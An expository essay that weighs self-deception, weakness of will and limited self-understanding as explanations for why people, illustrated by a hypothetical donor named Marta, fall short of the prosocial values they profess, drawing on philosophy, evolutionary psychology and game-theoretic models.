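# Self-deception or failure to live up to one's values: why people fall short of the prosocial values they profess

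## The gap between professed and practised values, and three readings of it

People who profess prosocial values, meaning values aimed at benefiting others, often do much less for others than their words suggest. Psychologists and philosophers study this mismatch under several names, among them the value-action gap, moral hypocrisy and weakness of will, and each name is associated with a different explanation. They disagree about whether people ever really held the values they profess and, if they did, what keeps them from acting on those values.

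Marta, a hypothetical donor, earns $60,000 a year. She says she cares about people in distant countries whom she will never meet, and she has pledged 5% of her income, or $3,000, to charities that work there. By the end of the year she has given $300, or 0.5% of her income. She made the pledge freely, and nothing prevented her from paying it.

On the self-deception reading, Marta does not care about distant strangers, or cares about them enough to give roughly $300, and has come to believe she cares more because the belief benefits her. Friends think well of a person who talks as she does, and she talks that way most convincingly if she believes it. She isn't lying, but she is mistaken about how much she cares, and her giving already matches what she wants.

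On the failure reading, Marta describes her values accurately but fails to act on them. She judges that she ought to send the money, but month after month she spends it on something more immediate. Anyone who looked only at her bank statement would misjudge her, just as a smoker's purchases are a poor guide to whether the smoker wants to quit.

According to the interpretability reading, people fall short of their values because they cannot see their own or each other's motives clearly. Marta blames an expensive year for the missing $2,700. Perhaps she actually gives only when a colleague comes round collecting, and has never noticed. Neither she nor her friends can check her motives, so nobody can hold anybody to a pledge. Marta has little self-interpretability, which is the ability to detect and correctly report what drives one's own choices.

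She may hold the value, give in to nearer temptations and hide the lapses from herself with a flattering belief, which may last because no one checks it. Which reading is right then depends on which of her beliefs is false. If it is "I care about strangers", the self-deception reading is right. If it is "I am doing about as much as I promised", she has deceived herself about her conduct but still holds the value, so the failure reading still applies. The bank statement shows $300 in both cases, but her response to it might help distinguish them. Setting up a standing order would be evidence that she holds the value, and finding a fresh reason to keep the money would be evidence that she doesn't. Even this test is weak, because setting up a standing order in front of a friend also earns her the friend's good opinion.

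### The exchange of July 2024

In *Friendship is transactional, unconditional friendship is insurance*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, Ruby (2024) argued that people make friends because they get something out of it, and that the later promise to stay through illness or ruin works like a mutual insurance policy. For example, two people become friends over years of playing basketball, and when an injury to one of them ends the games for good, the other stays, expecting the same in return. On Ruby's account, neither needs to think of it in those terms, because evolution selected for the strategy and people follow it by instinct, feeling attachment.

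An anonymous commenter quoted at length from "Socialism, self-deception, and spontaneous order", an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams. Williams holds that most cooperation outside the family is mutualistic, meaning that people keep it up because each party benefits. In his view, they sincerely believe they take part for nobler reasons.

Another user, "the gears to ascension", replied that self-deception is not a satisfying answer. The user agrees that people's motives don't match their self-descriptions, that failing to notice this is an error, that people often shape their stories to look good, and that self-deception is part of what goes wrong, but denies that people therefore cannot care about each other except when it benefits them. The user calls the gap "a failure to implement ones' own values" and identifies the "real me" with the person who cooperates out of care, thus endorsing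 the self-description that Williams calls self-deceptive. On this view, the present self falls short because it is not "self-and-other-interpretable" enough to demand such conduct of itself reliably. The idea is that people who could understand themselves and one another could hold each other to cooperating.

Williams and the gears to ascension are closer than the reply's opening suggests. The same comment also quotes Williams as denying that people are "Machiavellian psychopaths" underneath and accepting that they have empathy, prosocial instincts and a sense of fairness, though all are limited. Both would agree that some concern for strangers lies behind Marta's $300 and that her talk of $3,000 makes her look better than her record does. They disagree about where she goes wrong: the gears to ascension faults the $300, because that is where she fails to be the person she wants to be, while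 Williams faults the story she tells about the $3,000.

The reply is weak evidence, because it is one person's statement of where their loyalties lie, and someone who had deceived themselves about their motives would say the same thing just as sincerely. But Williams's diagnosis is also incomplete. A person who learns that she has misdescribed herself can fix the error by changing the description. If she also wants the description to be true, she has a reason to change her conduct. The term "self-deception" does not distinguish between these two cases.

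### The terms, applied to Marta

A professed value is one that a person says they hold, sincerely or not. Marta professes the 5% when she signs the pledge. An endorsed value is one that a person stands by on reflection and wants to act on. Marta endorses the 5% only if she would still stand by it after thinking it over alone, with the figures in front of her.

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that to judge sincerely that one ought to do something now is to do it, if one is physically and psychologically able. So if Marta could pay and did not, she never fully judged that she ought to. When she said "I really should give more", she would have been using "should" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to report what most people would say she should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008, revised September 2025) concedes that people do pay lip service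 to standards they don't accept, but finds it highly doubtful that this explains every apparent case. The best reason for doubt is J. L. Austin's example of a diner at a college high table who is tempted by an ice cream cut into one portion per person. He takes two portions, calmly and without losing control, and may be acting against his principles as he does it. Most readers will recognise the experience. If he really can be acting against his principles, conduct is evidence of a person's values but not proof.

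An evolutionary reason is why natural selection favoured a trait, while a proximate motive is what moves a person at the time of acting. Selection may have favoured generosity because generous people gained allies, but when Marta gives $50 after a flood, she is thinking only of a photograph of a submerged street. A second anonymous comment under Ruby's post argues that caring for others may have been the policy that survived, but that it would still be false to say people care about others only in order to survive. The thread also shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of explanation. A user named Dagon listed motives such as virtue, the example of admired people and status, and observed that they feel very different from the inside. Ruby replied that each still needs explaining and that game theory explains it. Ruby may be right about where these motives came from, but Dagon was describing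 the motives themselves.

Biologists who stress the selfishness of genes can also accept the distinction. Alejandro Rosas notes that Richard Dawkins and George Williams both believed humans are capable of psychological altruism. Dan Williams accepts the distinction too, but he makes the stronger claim that self-interest shapes the proximate motives for mutualistic cooperation, so people need an incentive to keep it up. In *A Cooperative Species*, the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis disagree. They argue that the simplest explanation of people's motives for cooperating is that they enjoy it or feel morally obliged to do it, because they cooperate even where they are unlikely to meet again and can gain no reputation. The origins of generosity can't settle whether Dan Williams or Bowles and Gintis are right about Marta.

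Self-deception is harder to define. At a minimum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a motive or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Philosophers disagree over whether the person must intend to deceive themselves. The traditional model treats self-deception like one person deceiving another, so Marta would know that she gives very little and set out to make herself believe that she gives a lot. This model has two problems, because she would have to believe both things at once and fall for a trick while knowing it was one.

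Alfred Mele avoids both difficulties by dropping the requirement of intention. He first proposed that people deceive themselves if their belief is false, a motive biases how they handle the relevant evidence, this bias produces the belief, and the evidence they have supports the opposite. He later added the conditions that they consciously think there is a significant chance they are wrong and mistakenly regard their reasoning as properly directed. The bias can arise because a person would mind one mistake more than another. A man who loves a certain chocolate would rather believe falsely that its makers treat farmers well than believe falsely that they exploit them, so he demands stronger evidence for the bad news than for the good. Marta checks her statement line by line for a double charge from the gym but has never added up her donations. By Mele's standard, she can deceive herself about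 her generosity without having planned to.

Weakness of will, or akrasia, is knowingly acting against one's own better judgement. In Donald Davidson's definition, the person acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Marta's pledge comes to $250 a month. She shows weakness of will if, on payday, she concludes that sending the $250 would be better than a weekend at the coast, knows that she could send it, and books the weekend anyway. If she forgot the pledge, it isn't weakness of will, because she did not act against a judgement she was making. Nor is it weakness of will if she reconsidered and decided that 0.5% was the right amount, though she should then stop telling people 5%.

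Rai and Holyoak (2011) describe the ordinary charge of hypocrisy as the claim that someone applies different moral standards to essentially identical cases, and does so dishonestly or at least self-deceptively. Marta would be open to this charge if she called a colleague mean for breaking a pledge of the same size but excused herself. If she knows her own total and lets the office believe it is ten times higher, she is also practising impression management, the conscious shaping of how one appears to others, which requires no self-deception.

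Psychologists use a narrower notion that concerns motives. Daniel Batson and Elizabeth Thompson, in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, define moral hypocrisy as the goal of appearing moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires, and moral integrity as the goal of actually being moral. They also describe overpowered integrity, where a person sets out to be moral but gives up once the sacrifice becomes clear. Marta may have wanted credit for the pledge from the start while hoping to keep the money, or she may have meant it in January and abandoned it when the heating bill came. Batson and Thompson report evidence of both patterns, so a single reading is unlikely to cover everybody, although finding both in a group does not show how often they occur together in one person.

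### A recent measure of the gap

Marta's tenfold shortfall is made up for the example, but *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026) measured how closely professed and enacted values matched in 55 people born and living in the United States. Participants first filled in a standard questionnaire, rating how much they resembled the people in a series of short portraits, which gave them a score on each of ten basic values such as security, power, benevolence and universalism. They then worked through more than a hundred situations drawn from advice-seeking posts on Reddit. In one, a separated mother learns that her former partner is about to introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend without consulting her. Each situation came with four possible actions, each written to express a different value, and the researchers treated the values a person kept choosing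 as the ones that person enacted. The correlation between self-reported and enacted values was about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the two are unrelated.

The correlation of 0.41 is a rough estimate. Eight of the 55 participants failed the attention checks, which left 47. The correlation also appears to compare the group's average profile on one test with its average profile on the other, which would mean it is calculated across only ten values, not 47 people. If the ten values are treated as independent, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.8, which includes both no relation and quite a strong one. When a situation was repeated with its options in a different order, participants gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. Averaging across the group should remove much of this inconsistency, but it would make any estimate of how far a particular person strays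 from their stated values less precise.

The study measured "enacted" values by asking participants to choose how to handle a stranger's problem, from options written by language models. (Language models were the study's main subject, and the human group was there for comparison.) Participants had to give up nothing themselves, so their choices are closer to Marta advising a friend about charity than to Marta paying. The ten values include pleasure, achievement and power, so the result is not specifically about care for others. A correlation would also miss Marta's problem. If everyone gave exactly a tenth of what they had pledged, pledges and gifts would correlate perfectly, but everyone would fall as far short as she does.

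Huang and colleagues call their result a "knowledge-action gap" and describe people as recognising the appropriate values without consistently acting on them. The human data do not establish this failure reading. Apart from two experts who checked a sample of the questions, only the language models were tested on whether they could pick out the action that matched a given value. The participants' questionnaire answers might have been accurate reports of values that they then neglected, or the answers might have been flattering and the participants' choices closer to their real values. We would expect a low correlation in either case.

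## The case for self-deception

If Marta cares less about distant strangers than she believes, something must explain her mistake. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. Someone who knowingly lies has to keep track of the truth, steer the conversation away from it and hide any nervousness, and a listener may notice the effort. Believing the false story avoids this risk because there is nothing to hide. Trace (2026), in *7 Ideas That Should Make You Distrust Your Own Mind*, concludes that the conscious self is the victim of the deception, not its author. In a 2011 article, William von Hippel and Trivers added that believing a false story takes less effort than lying, and that people may be more lenient towards someone who misled them in good faith.

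If Marta knew she didn't care about the world's poor, she might hesitate when someone asked how much she gives, and that could expose her. If she believes she does care, she answers without hesitating and keeps both her friends' trust and the $2,700.

Self-deception helps Marta only if her friends are fairly good at catching liars. Otherwise she could lie just as successfully and still know the truth. Her false belief must also have little influence on her spending, because if she acted on it, she would pay the full $3,000 and gain nothing from the deception. So whatever decides how she spends her money has to be partly separate from what she thinks and says about herself.

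### The conscious mind as press secretary

The psychologist Robert Kurzban described this separation by comparing the conscious mind to a government's press secretary. A press secretary doesn't make decisions but presents them to the public in the best available light, and may be more convincing for not knowing the real reasons behind them. Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson made a similar idea central to *The Elephant in the Brain*, their book on hidden motives. In a passage quoted in Eliason's notes on the book, they call self-deception "a ploy our brains use to look good while behaving badly".

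Hanson's favourite example is medicine. 80,000 Hours' *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018) describes his explanation of why a group of doctors went to extremes in treating a king. He suspects that, whatever they believed about medicine, they also wanted the king and the public to see how much they cared, and only drastic treatment could prove they had tried everything. He thinks a similar wish to show family and friends that we care explains much of what is odd about modern medicine, and that people are also mostly wrong about why they support charities, schools and political causes. But the doctors may also have wanted to save the king. People can have a hidden motive as well as the one they admit to, so finding the hidden one doesn't show that the admitted one was false.

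In Minds Almost Meeting's *Hidden Motives*, a conversation between Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson accepts that nobody can identify a hidden motive from one case. The excuse that the dog ate the homework works only because dogs sometimes do eat homework. To find out whether children are making it up, one would have to compare many of them, checking for instance whether those with more dogs lose more homework. Even then, he says, one might learn little about a particular child.

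In a harder case from Callard, two friends promise not to tell each other's secrets, but the promise they actually live by may be not to let each other find out when they do. Hanson suggests testing this by looking at what information they seek. Friends who care only about being exposed will watch for leaks that other people might hear of, and take little interest in leaks that only they themselves could discover. By the same test, it would count against Marta if she always knew what the office thought she gave but never what she actually gave.

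Hanson doubts that giving in secret proves a donor wants to help. He says that few people give anonymously and that most of those who do tell their associates. He then imagines a donor who tells no one and whose gift has a 1% chance of being discovered. If people who discover it give her a hundred times the usual credit, she earns as much credit on average as she would by giving openly. The argument depends heavily on the hundredfold increase, for which he offers no evidence. If discovery brought only five times the usual credit, she would earn on average 5% of what she would by giving openly, and secrecy would be a poor way to build a reputation. And if open and secret gifts both count as reputation-seeking, it is hard to say what a donor could do that would count against the theory.

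Callard sees less value in a perfectly secret gift. She wouldn't want to betray a friend, and she would also want the friend to know she hadn't. A person can want to do a good act and also want credit for it.

Hanson's *What Hidden Motives Imply* (2026) predicts two patterns if people often act on motives they won't endorse even privately. People should talk more vaguely and symbolically the closer they come to discussing their motives, and bosses, salespeople and authors who are good at motivating others should know tricks that work without understanding why. Hanson believes both patterns are strong and infers that people have hidden motives in many areas of life, perhaps most. He argues that simple ignorance doesn't explain the vagueness, because it would not make people vaguer as they came to understand a subject better. This difference would be a good way to tell the explanations apart,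 but he is reporting an impression and gives no measurements.

Hanson also suggests that hidden motives explain why so few scholars have followed up the book, but they might equally have ignored it because they found the evidence thin. He concedes that people's stated motives usually have some influence, though far less than people think. This more modest claim is easier to defend, and it is compatible with Marta having given her $300 partly because she cares.

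### Williams's argument

Dan Williams, whose essay began the dispute in the 2024 thread, applies the press-secretary comparison to cooperation. His argument has four steps:

1. Outside the family, most human cooperation is mutualistic. People help because they depend on one another, because they expect favours in return, or because helping wins them a good reputation.
2. People generally keep up this kind of cooperation only when it benefits them, so they value it as a means to something else.
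3. When they describe it, however, they say that they help because others need help or because it is the right thing to do.
4. They sincerely believe this description because it makes them look good. Others are wary of people who calculate what they will get out of helping, and trust those who seem not to.

He concludes that people deceive themselves about why they cooperate. In the 2024 thread, he denies that they are secretly heartless and says only that self-serving motives often play a larger part than they like to admit. This caveat conflicts with the second step. If people value cooperation only as a means, care plays no part in it, but under the caveat care may play a substantial part. Marta could accept the weaker claim and still truthfully say that she cares about strangers, as long as she stopped saying how much she cares.

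Williams (2026), in *You Can’t Abolish The Profit Motive*, further supports the view that self-interest is pervasive. He argues that competition for advantage and status is approximately conserved, so if a group outlaws one form, its members take up another. Communist regimes that abolished private profit got fierce competition for political power and favour. Your Party, an anti-capitalist party launched in Britain in 2025 and committed to solidarity, split into rival factions within months. These cases are good evidence that high ideals don't remove rivalry, but weaker evidence about why people cooperate, because members of a faction can want to lead it and also want what it stands for. Williams also chose the examples to illustrate his claim, and without some measure of rivalry before and after, it is hard to know whether it stayed at the same level or just didn't disappear.

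Jonathan Goodman's *Invisible Rivals* (2025) also stresses how people compete and exploit one another while appearing to cooperate. That would support Williams's account of the limits of cooperation. But someone who exploits others while talking about fairness may know what they are doing, and they are deceiving themselves only if they also believe what they say.

The weakest step in the argument is from "people cooperate only when it pays" to "people value cooperation as a means". Williams observes that people often lose the motive to help those they don't depend on, such as rivals and outsiders. This shows that the motive depends on circumstances, but not what people want when they have it. A man may stop caring about a friend some years after she moves abroad, but while he cared, he may have wanted her to be well for her own sake.

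Marta gives to charity when a colleague comes round collecting. She may want the colleague's good opinion, or the collection may remind her of people she cares about. One test is whether she would stop giving if she learned that the charity had wasted the money and that her colleague would never find out about the waste. If she wanted only the good opinion, she would have no reason to stop. Experiments on altruistic motives use the same principle, separating the chance to help from the rewards of helping.

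### Callard's objection and Williams's answer

Callard objects to treating evolutionary reasons as hidden motives. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but she says that learning this teaches her nothing about her own desires, because what she wants seems so different from the goal in the evolutionary explanation. Plenty of people are very interested in sex but not in having children, and they aren't mistaken about what they want. The anonymous commenter in the 2024 thread made the same point about caring for others.

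Hanson replies that evolution explains details that people's own accounts leave out, such as why men are drawn to signs of youth and health. He adds that people present their immediate reasons as if they were complete explanations. But a man who can't explain a taste isn't wrong about having it. He would be wrong only if he claimed to have explained it completely, and people who say "I wanted to help" don't usually claim that.

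Hanson is more persuasive about medicine. He says that when he is ill, he reminds himself that the doctor probably won't be able to do much and that much of the point is for people to show they care about each other. He can then worry less about whether he gets an appointment today. If this works, he probably wanted the appointment partly for reassurance, because getting reassurance another way makes the appointment less urgent. Callard would allow this sort of motive. She distinguishes motives that people would recognise if they had to reflect on the facts from evolutionary purposes that no amount of reflection would turn into their aims. Hanson is less concerned with the distinction, since he would want to discourage a murder whether the killer's hatred was conscious or unconscious. That is reasonable for someone designing punishments, but it doesn't help with Marta, because the question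 is whether she holds the value she professes.

Williams had already accepted that people have sex because it feels good and look after their children because they love them, whatever the evolutionary reasons. But his claim about cooperation is about proximate motives, so Callard's objection doesn't refute it.

Williams writes that because cooperation serves to promote self-interest, people are generally motivated to cooperate only when it benefits them. The same reasoning would show that parents love their children only when this spreads the parents' genes, a conclusion he rejects. So he can't infer people's motives from cooperation's evolutionary function, and needs evidence about the motives themselves.

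### Cooperating without looking at the cost

Williams does explain why cooperation might look less selfish than it is. He says that people distrust those who calculate, so we develop robust prosocial instincts that make us appear not to calculate. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak (2015) studied how this could happen, using a model in which one person can cooperate without checking how much they would give up by doing so.

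Suppose Marta's neighbour Ines regularly needs a favour. Each time, Marta can look at what she would gain by refusing and then answer, or she can agree without looking. Ines sees whether Marta looked and whether she helped, and then decides whether to continue the relationship. The following numbers are invented but meet the model's conditions.

Each favour Marta does for Ines leaves both of them better off by 10, including what Marta gets from the relationship. As long as Ines stays, there is a 90% chance of another favour coming up, so if Marta always helps, she can expect 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 in total. She would gain 20 by refusing in nine rounds out of ten, and 300 in the other one, perhaps because the favour clashes with a well-paid day's work. Whenever she refuses, Ines loses 150.

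For Marta to do best by helping without looking, four things have to be true:

- **The large temptation is worth more than the relationship.** Since 300 is more than 100, a Marta who looked would refuse when she saw it.
- **The average temptation is worth less than the relationship.** It comes to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 48, which is less than 100.
- **Ines is better off alone than with someone who looks.** A person who helps only when the temptation is small gives her an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 a round.
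- **Ines can tell whether Marta looked.**

Under these conditions Ines leaves if Marta looks, even when Marta then helps, because she expects Marta to let her down eventually. Marta therefore gets 48 on average by looking and 100 by not looking. Neither can do better by changing only her own behaviour.

The result is fragile. If the large temptation came up in 30% of rounds, the average temptation would rise to 104 and Marta would do better to look. If the chance of another round fell to 50%, the relationship would be worth only 20, and she would again do better to look.

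A person who helps without looking needn't have any false belief about herself. If this Marta says "I didn't think about what it would cost me", she is right. Helping this way benefits her, which may be why she came to do it, but she doesn't consider the benefit when she helps. When the large temptation arrives, she gives up 300 to preserve something worth 100. She may do this because she cares about Ines, in which case she is right to describe herself as caring. The model describes what she does, not what she feels, so it doesn't prove that she cares. Someone could decide not to look purely to win trust. But the model undermines the inference that people who benefit from seeming uncalculating must be secretly calculating.

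Trivers can reply that there is a better strategy. Suppose Marta weighs up the temptation without being aware of it, helps as usual when it is small, and sincerely finds that she has a headache when it is large. If Ines notices nothing until Marta refuses, and leaves only then, Marta can expect about 205, twice as much as she gets by not looking. Which disposition does better therefore depends on how well other people detect calculation that the person is unaware of. Hanson suggests that they detect a good deal of it. In the conversation with Callard, he says that the best way to convince people that you embrace their norms is often to embrace them, because lying is hard and people give themselves away in many ways. Trivers's explanation of self-deception also relies on people giving themselves away, but if they reveal their unconscious calculation too, actually caring about others is the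 safest way to appear caring.

The two dispositions lead to different behaviour only when helping requires a large sacrifice, so evidence from small favours can't distinguish them. If people start making excuses just when the sacrifice grows, that would fit the self-deception reading, but it would also fit the failure reading, because a person who cares but is weak-willed gives in to large temptations more often than to small ones.

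The model is also about partners who can end the relationship. The people Marta's donations would reach can't do that, so the model applies to them only indirectly, if her friends take her generosity to strangers as a sign of how she would treat a friend.

*A Cooperative Species*, discussed earlier, takes generosity towards strangers whom people will never meet again as a sign that they aren't doing it for a reward. Another evolutionary model, in *Why humans might help strangers*, describes how such generosity could have evolved out of concern for reputation. People can never be sure that nobody is watching, and being seen to refuse help may harm them more than helping unseen. If helping sets someone back 10 units and being caught refusing sets them back 300, helping is the better choice whenever the chance of being seen is above about 3%. Natural selection might therefore have favoured people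 who act as though somebody is usually watching.

This weakens the argument that generosity to strangers can't have a selfish origin. It gives little support to Williams's claim about motives, because an impulse with a selfish origin could still move people who aren't thinking about being seen.

### What would make the belief self-deceptive

Suppose Williams is right and Marta gives mainly for her reputation while sincerely believing that she gives because she cares. Her belief is false, but she may have picked it up from the people around her, who all describe their own giving that way. Self-deception requires more than a false belief, and accounts of it differ on what else is needed.

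Donald Davidson, who treats self-deception as intentional, tried to explain how a person could fool herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account requires only a boundary within the mind that keeps certain conflicting attitudes apart, whereas some other philosophers suppose that the deceiving part of the mind has its own beliefs and intentions. A person can believe both a claim and its opposite as long as she never puts the two together. But on Davidson's account she must hold the unwelcome belief, because recognising the truth prompts her to cultivate the falsehood.

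To show that Marta is self-deceived in this sense, one would have to show that she believes on some level that she gives for her reputation. Finding that she gives more when people are watching wouldn't be enough. If she opened every email from the charity except the one with her annual total, that would be better evidence, since she would seem to have some idea of what it contained.

Other defenders of the intentional view argue that the deception happens over time. The encyclopedia gives the example of an official who destroys the records of her illegal conduct and forges innocent ones, expecting to forget what she has done. A year later she has forgotten, and she reads the forgeries and believes them. This account avoids the problem of believing two opposite things at once, but most self-deception doesn't happen this way. For example, an academic can convince herself that her paper is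 excellent while reading accurate criticisms of it in a rejection letter.

Alfred Mele's account is less demanding, since Marta needn't intend to deceive herself or ever know the truth. But one of his conditions is that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is wrong. Williams's cooperators, who believe passionately in their own good motives, may not meet it. They could still be self-deceived, because Mele offers his conditions as jointly sufficient, not as necessary. But one can't use those conditions to show that people with no doubts are self-deceived.

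Trivers's theory fits Mele's account better than Davidson's, because a bias that evolved to help people persuade others doesn't require an intention to deceive oneself. The theory may also help answer an objection that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raised to accounts like Mele's. People have many strong wishes that don't distort their beliefs, so these accounts need to explain why some wishes do. Mele answers that some mistakes do a person more harm than others. Marta badly wants more money in her account, but if she believed she had it, her rent payment would bounce. Overestimating her generosity does her little harm and, if Trivers is right, helps her make friends.

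The press-secretary comparison has its own difficulty, because a press secretary who was never told the real reasons for a policy is uninformed rather than self-deceived when she repeats the official ones. If Marta's conscious mind has no access to her motives, she isn't mishandling evidence about them when she looks inward and finds only kindness. Her problem would be closer to the one the interpretability reading describes.

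But she has other evidence, such as her bank statement and her memory of when she gave and who was there. If she avoids adding up her donations because she suspects the total is low, there is a good case that she is deceiving herself about how much she gives. It is harder to show that she is deceiving herself about why she gives, because her records fit more than one motive.

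## The case for failing to carry out a value one endorses

Marta's bank records are also what we would expect if she cared about distant strangers as much as she says but often failed to act on that concern. This reading assumes that weakness of will is possible. Most people would say they have experienced it, but philosophers since Plato have disputed whether it is possible.

### Socrates and Aristotle

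In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to them will carry on with a worse one. He thinks people always choose what looks best to them, so anyone who picks the worse option has misjudged it. On his view, Marta booked her weekend at the coast because she thought it was, at that moment, the better use of the $250, so she needs to correct a mistake, and more willpower wouldn't help. Hare's claim that a sincere "ought" leads to action, discussed earlier, is a modern version of this position.

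Aristotle objected in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates's view contradicts what we plainly see people do, but his own explanation keeps part of it. He argued that a person can have knowledge without using it, as someone asleep or drunk does. A drunk man can recite a philosopher's verses without thinking about their meaning, and Marta might say "I really ought to send the money" in much the same way while she types her card number into a hotel's website.

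Aristotle also noticed that people lapse in two ways. Marta is weak if she works out her budget, decides to send the $250 and then gives in. She is impetuous if she sees a cheap train fare at lunch and buys it before she thinks of the pledge. He compared the weak-willed person to a city that has good laws but doesn't apply them, and the vicious person to a city that applies bad ones. Weak-willed people regret what they did, whereas vicious people don't, because they did what they thought was right. So if Marta regrets the year, that is some evidence for the failure reading, but only weak evidence, because her friends will think better of her for regretting it.

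The comparison with drunkenness doesn't fit every lapse. J. L. Austin's diner, who calmly takes a second portion of ice cream, seems to know what he is doing.

### Davidson's puzzle

Donald Davidson was certain that people sometimes act against their better judgement, and he wanted to explain why it seems impossible. He traced the problem to two plausible principles:

- If a person wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the one she wants more, if she intentionally does either.
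- If a person judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.

Together they imply that if Marta judges it better to send the money than to go to the coast, and thinks she could do either, she will never intentionally go to the coast instead.

Davidson's solution was to distinguish between two judgements. Marta sees that the trip would be restful, which favours going, and that the money would do more good elsewhere, which favours sending it. She judges that her reasons, taken together, favour sending it, but she hasn't yet concluded that sending it is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a detective who recognises that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't decided that Mustard did it. Davidson's two principles apply only to the final conclusion, so someone who stops short of it can act against the balance of her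 reasons without contradicting herself. If Marta did this, she would still be irrational, because she would break the rule that one should do what seems best in the light of all the relevant reasons one has.

Most later philosophers think this leaves out the cases that matter. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam has reached his conclusion and is acting against it, which Davidson's principles rule out.

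If Sam's case is possible, the principle to give up is probably the one that ties what people want most to what they judge best. Alfred Mele argues that the strength of a person's desire for something can differ from how much they value it, for instance because a reward is close. Marta's weekend is three days away, while her money would not help anyone for months, and she will never see the people it helps. She may value their welfare more than the weekend and still want the weekend more.

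A problem for Mele's view is that if a want moves Marta far out of proportion to how she values it, she may seem compelled, and then we could hardly blame her. One way to tell whether she is compelled is to ask whether a small change in her situation would have led her to act differently. Marta pays when a colleague comes round collecting, so she evidently can pay, and nothing compels her to spend the money on herself.

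### Resolutions, and judgements that shift

Richard Holton thinks that what people ordinarily call weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily, and that philosophers have been describing something else. A resolution is an intention formed to resist inclinations one expects to have later. Suppose I decide on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because I know I'll feel lazy then. I am weak-willed if I stay in on Tuesday out of laziness, but not if I stay in because I broke my leg that morning, since it is then reasonable to change the plan.

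Marta's pledge is a resolution in this sense. She signed it in January because she knew that in any given month she would rather spend the money on something else. According to Holton, temptation typically works by shifting a person's judgement about what is best. On payday, after a hard month, Marta sincerely concludes that she needs the weekend and that the charity can wait. By the following Wednesday she has returned to her January view and thinks she should have sent the money. She never acted against what she believed at the time. On Davidson's definition she merely changed her mind, but Holton would call her weak-willed, because the inclination that changed it was the one she made the pledge to resist.

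This makes the failure reading more plausible, since people who break promises rarely seem to be in agony as they do it. It also weakens the inference from conduct to values. Marta's spending shows what she thought best on payday, and she may think otherwise for the rest of the month. But a defender of the self-deception reading can reply that she may judge clearly on payday, when she has to give up the money, and that her January judgement may be the distorted one, because making a generous pledge is pleasant and costs nothing until the first payment. We can't tell from the shift alone which judgement to trust.

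Alison McIntyre adds that it matters how a person gives up a resolution. If Marta thinks, "I should have paid, and I didn't," she has lapsed but is honest about it. Suppose instead she reads one critical article the night before payday and decides that foreign aid doesn't work. She is no longer acting against her judgement, so on the traditional view she is not irrational. McIntyre thinks this view ranks the two cases in the wrong order, and that staying clear about one's reasons while failing to act on them is usually the lesser fault. In the second case Marta may also be deceiving herself in Mele's sense, if she found the article convincing because she wanted the weekend. Her weakness would then have led to a false belief about aid, not about how much she cares.

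Holton may be wrong about how people ordinarily use the term "weakness of will". Stroud and Svirsky (2025), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that he later grew less sure of his view, and experiments described in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that people apply the term loosely, to cases that have some of several features. This doesn't affect Marta's case much, because she can still hold the value whether she acts against her judgement or drops her resolution too easily.

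### Kant's three grades

Immanuel Kant tried to separate weakness from bad motives in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he described three grades of what he called the human propensity to evil:

- **Frailty.** A person sincerely adopts the right principle but finds, when the time comes, that inclination is stronger. Kant quotes the apostle Paul's complaint that he wants to do good and doesn't do it.
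- **Impurity.** A person means to do what is right, but duty alone isn't enough to move them, so they need some other incentive as well.
- **Depravity.** A person puts other incentives ahead of morality, and does what is right only when it suits them.

Marta is frail if she means to send $250 every month but keeps giving in to temptation. She is impure if she cares about the people the money would help but manages to give only when her colleague is watching. She is depraved, in Kant's sense, if her real policy is to help strangers only when it costs her next to nothing. Kant didn't think this required a wish to do evil, and he pointed out that a depraved person may behave perfectly well. In any of these cases, she could end the year having given $300.

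Someone who gives more when others are watching may still care, but too little to act on it without help. This impurity is easy to overlook because the same behavior can suggest that they never cared. Such a person wants both to appear moral and to be moral, so they don't clearly fit either side of Batson and Thompson's distinction, described earlier.

Kant held people responsible for all three grades, including frailty, though he regarded the guilt of frailty and impurity as unintentional and that of depravity as deliberate. He also thought that depravity involves self-deception about one's character. His account therefore allows for both failure and self-deception, and he expected them to apply to different people, or to the same person at different stages of corruption.

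### How far intentions change behaviour

People's intentions predict what they do fairly well. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 across many kinds of behaviour, which means that intentions account for about 28% of the variance in behaviour. But this doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who already runs three times a week will intend to run next week and will do it out of habit.

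Experiments are more informative. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, looked for studies that had randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions and then compared their later behaviour with that of a control group. Webb and Sheeran found 47 such tests. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person intended more strongly than about 75% of the control group but did more than only about 64% of it. (With no effect, both figures would be 50%.)

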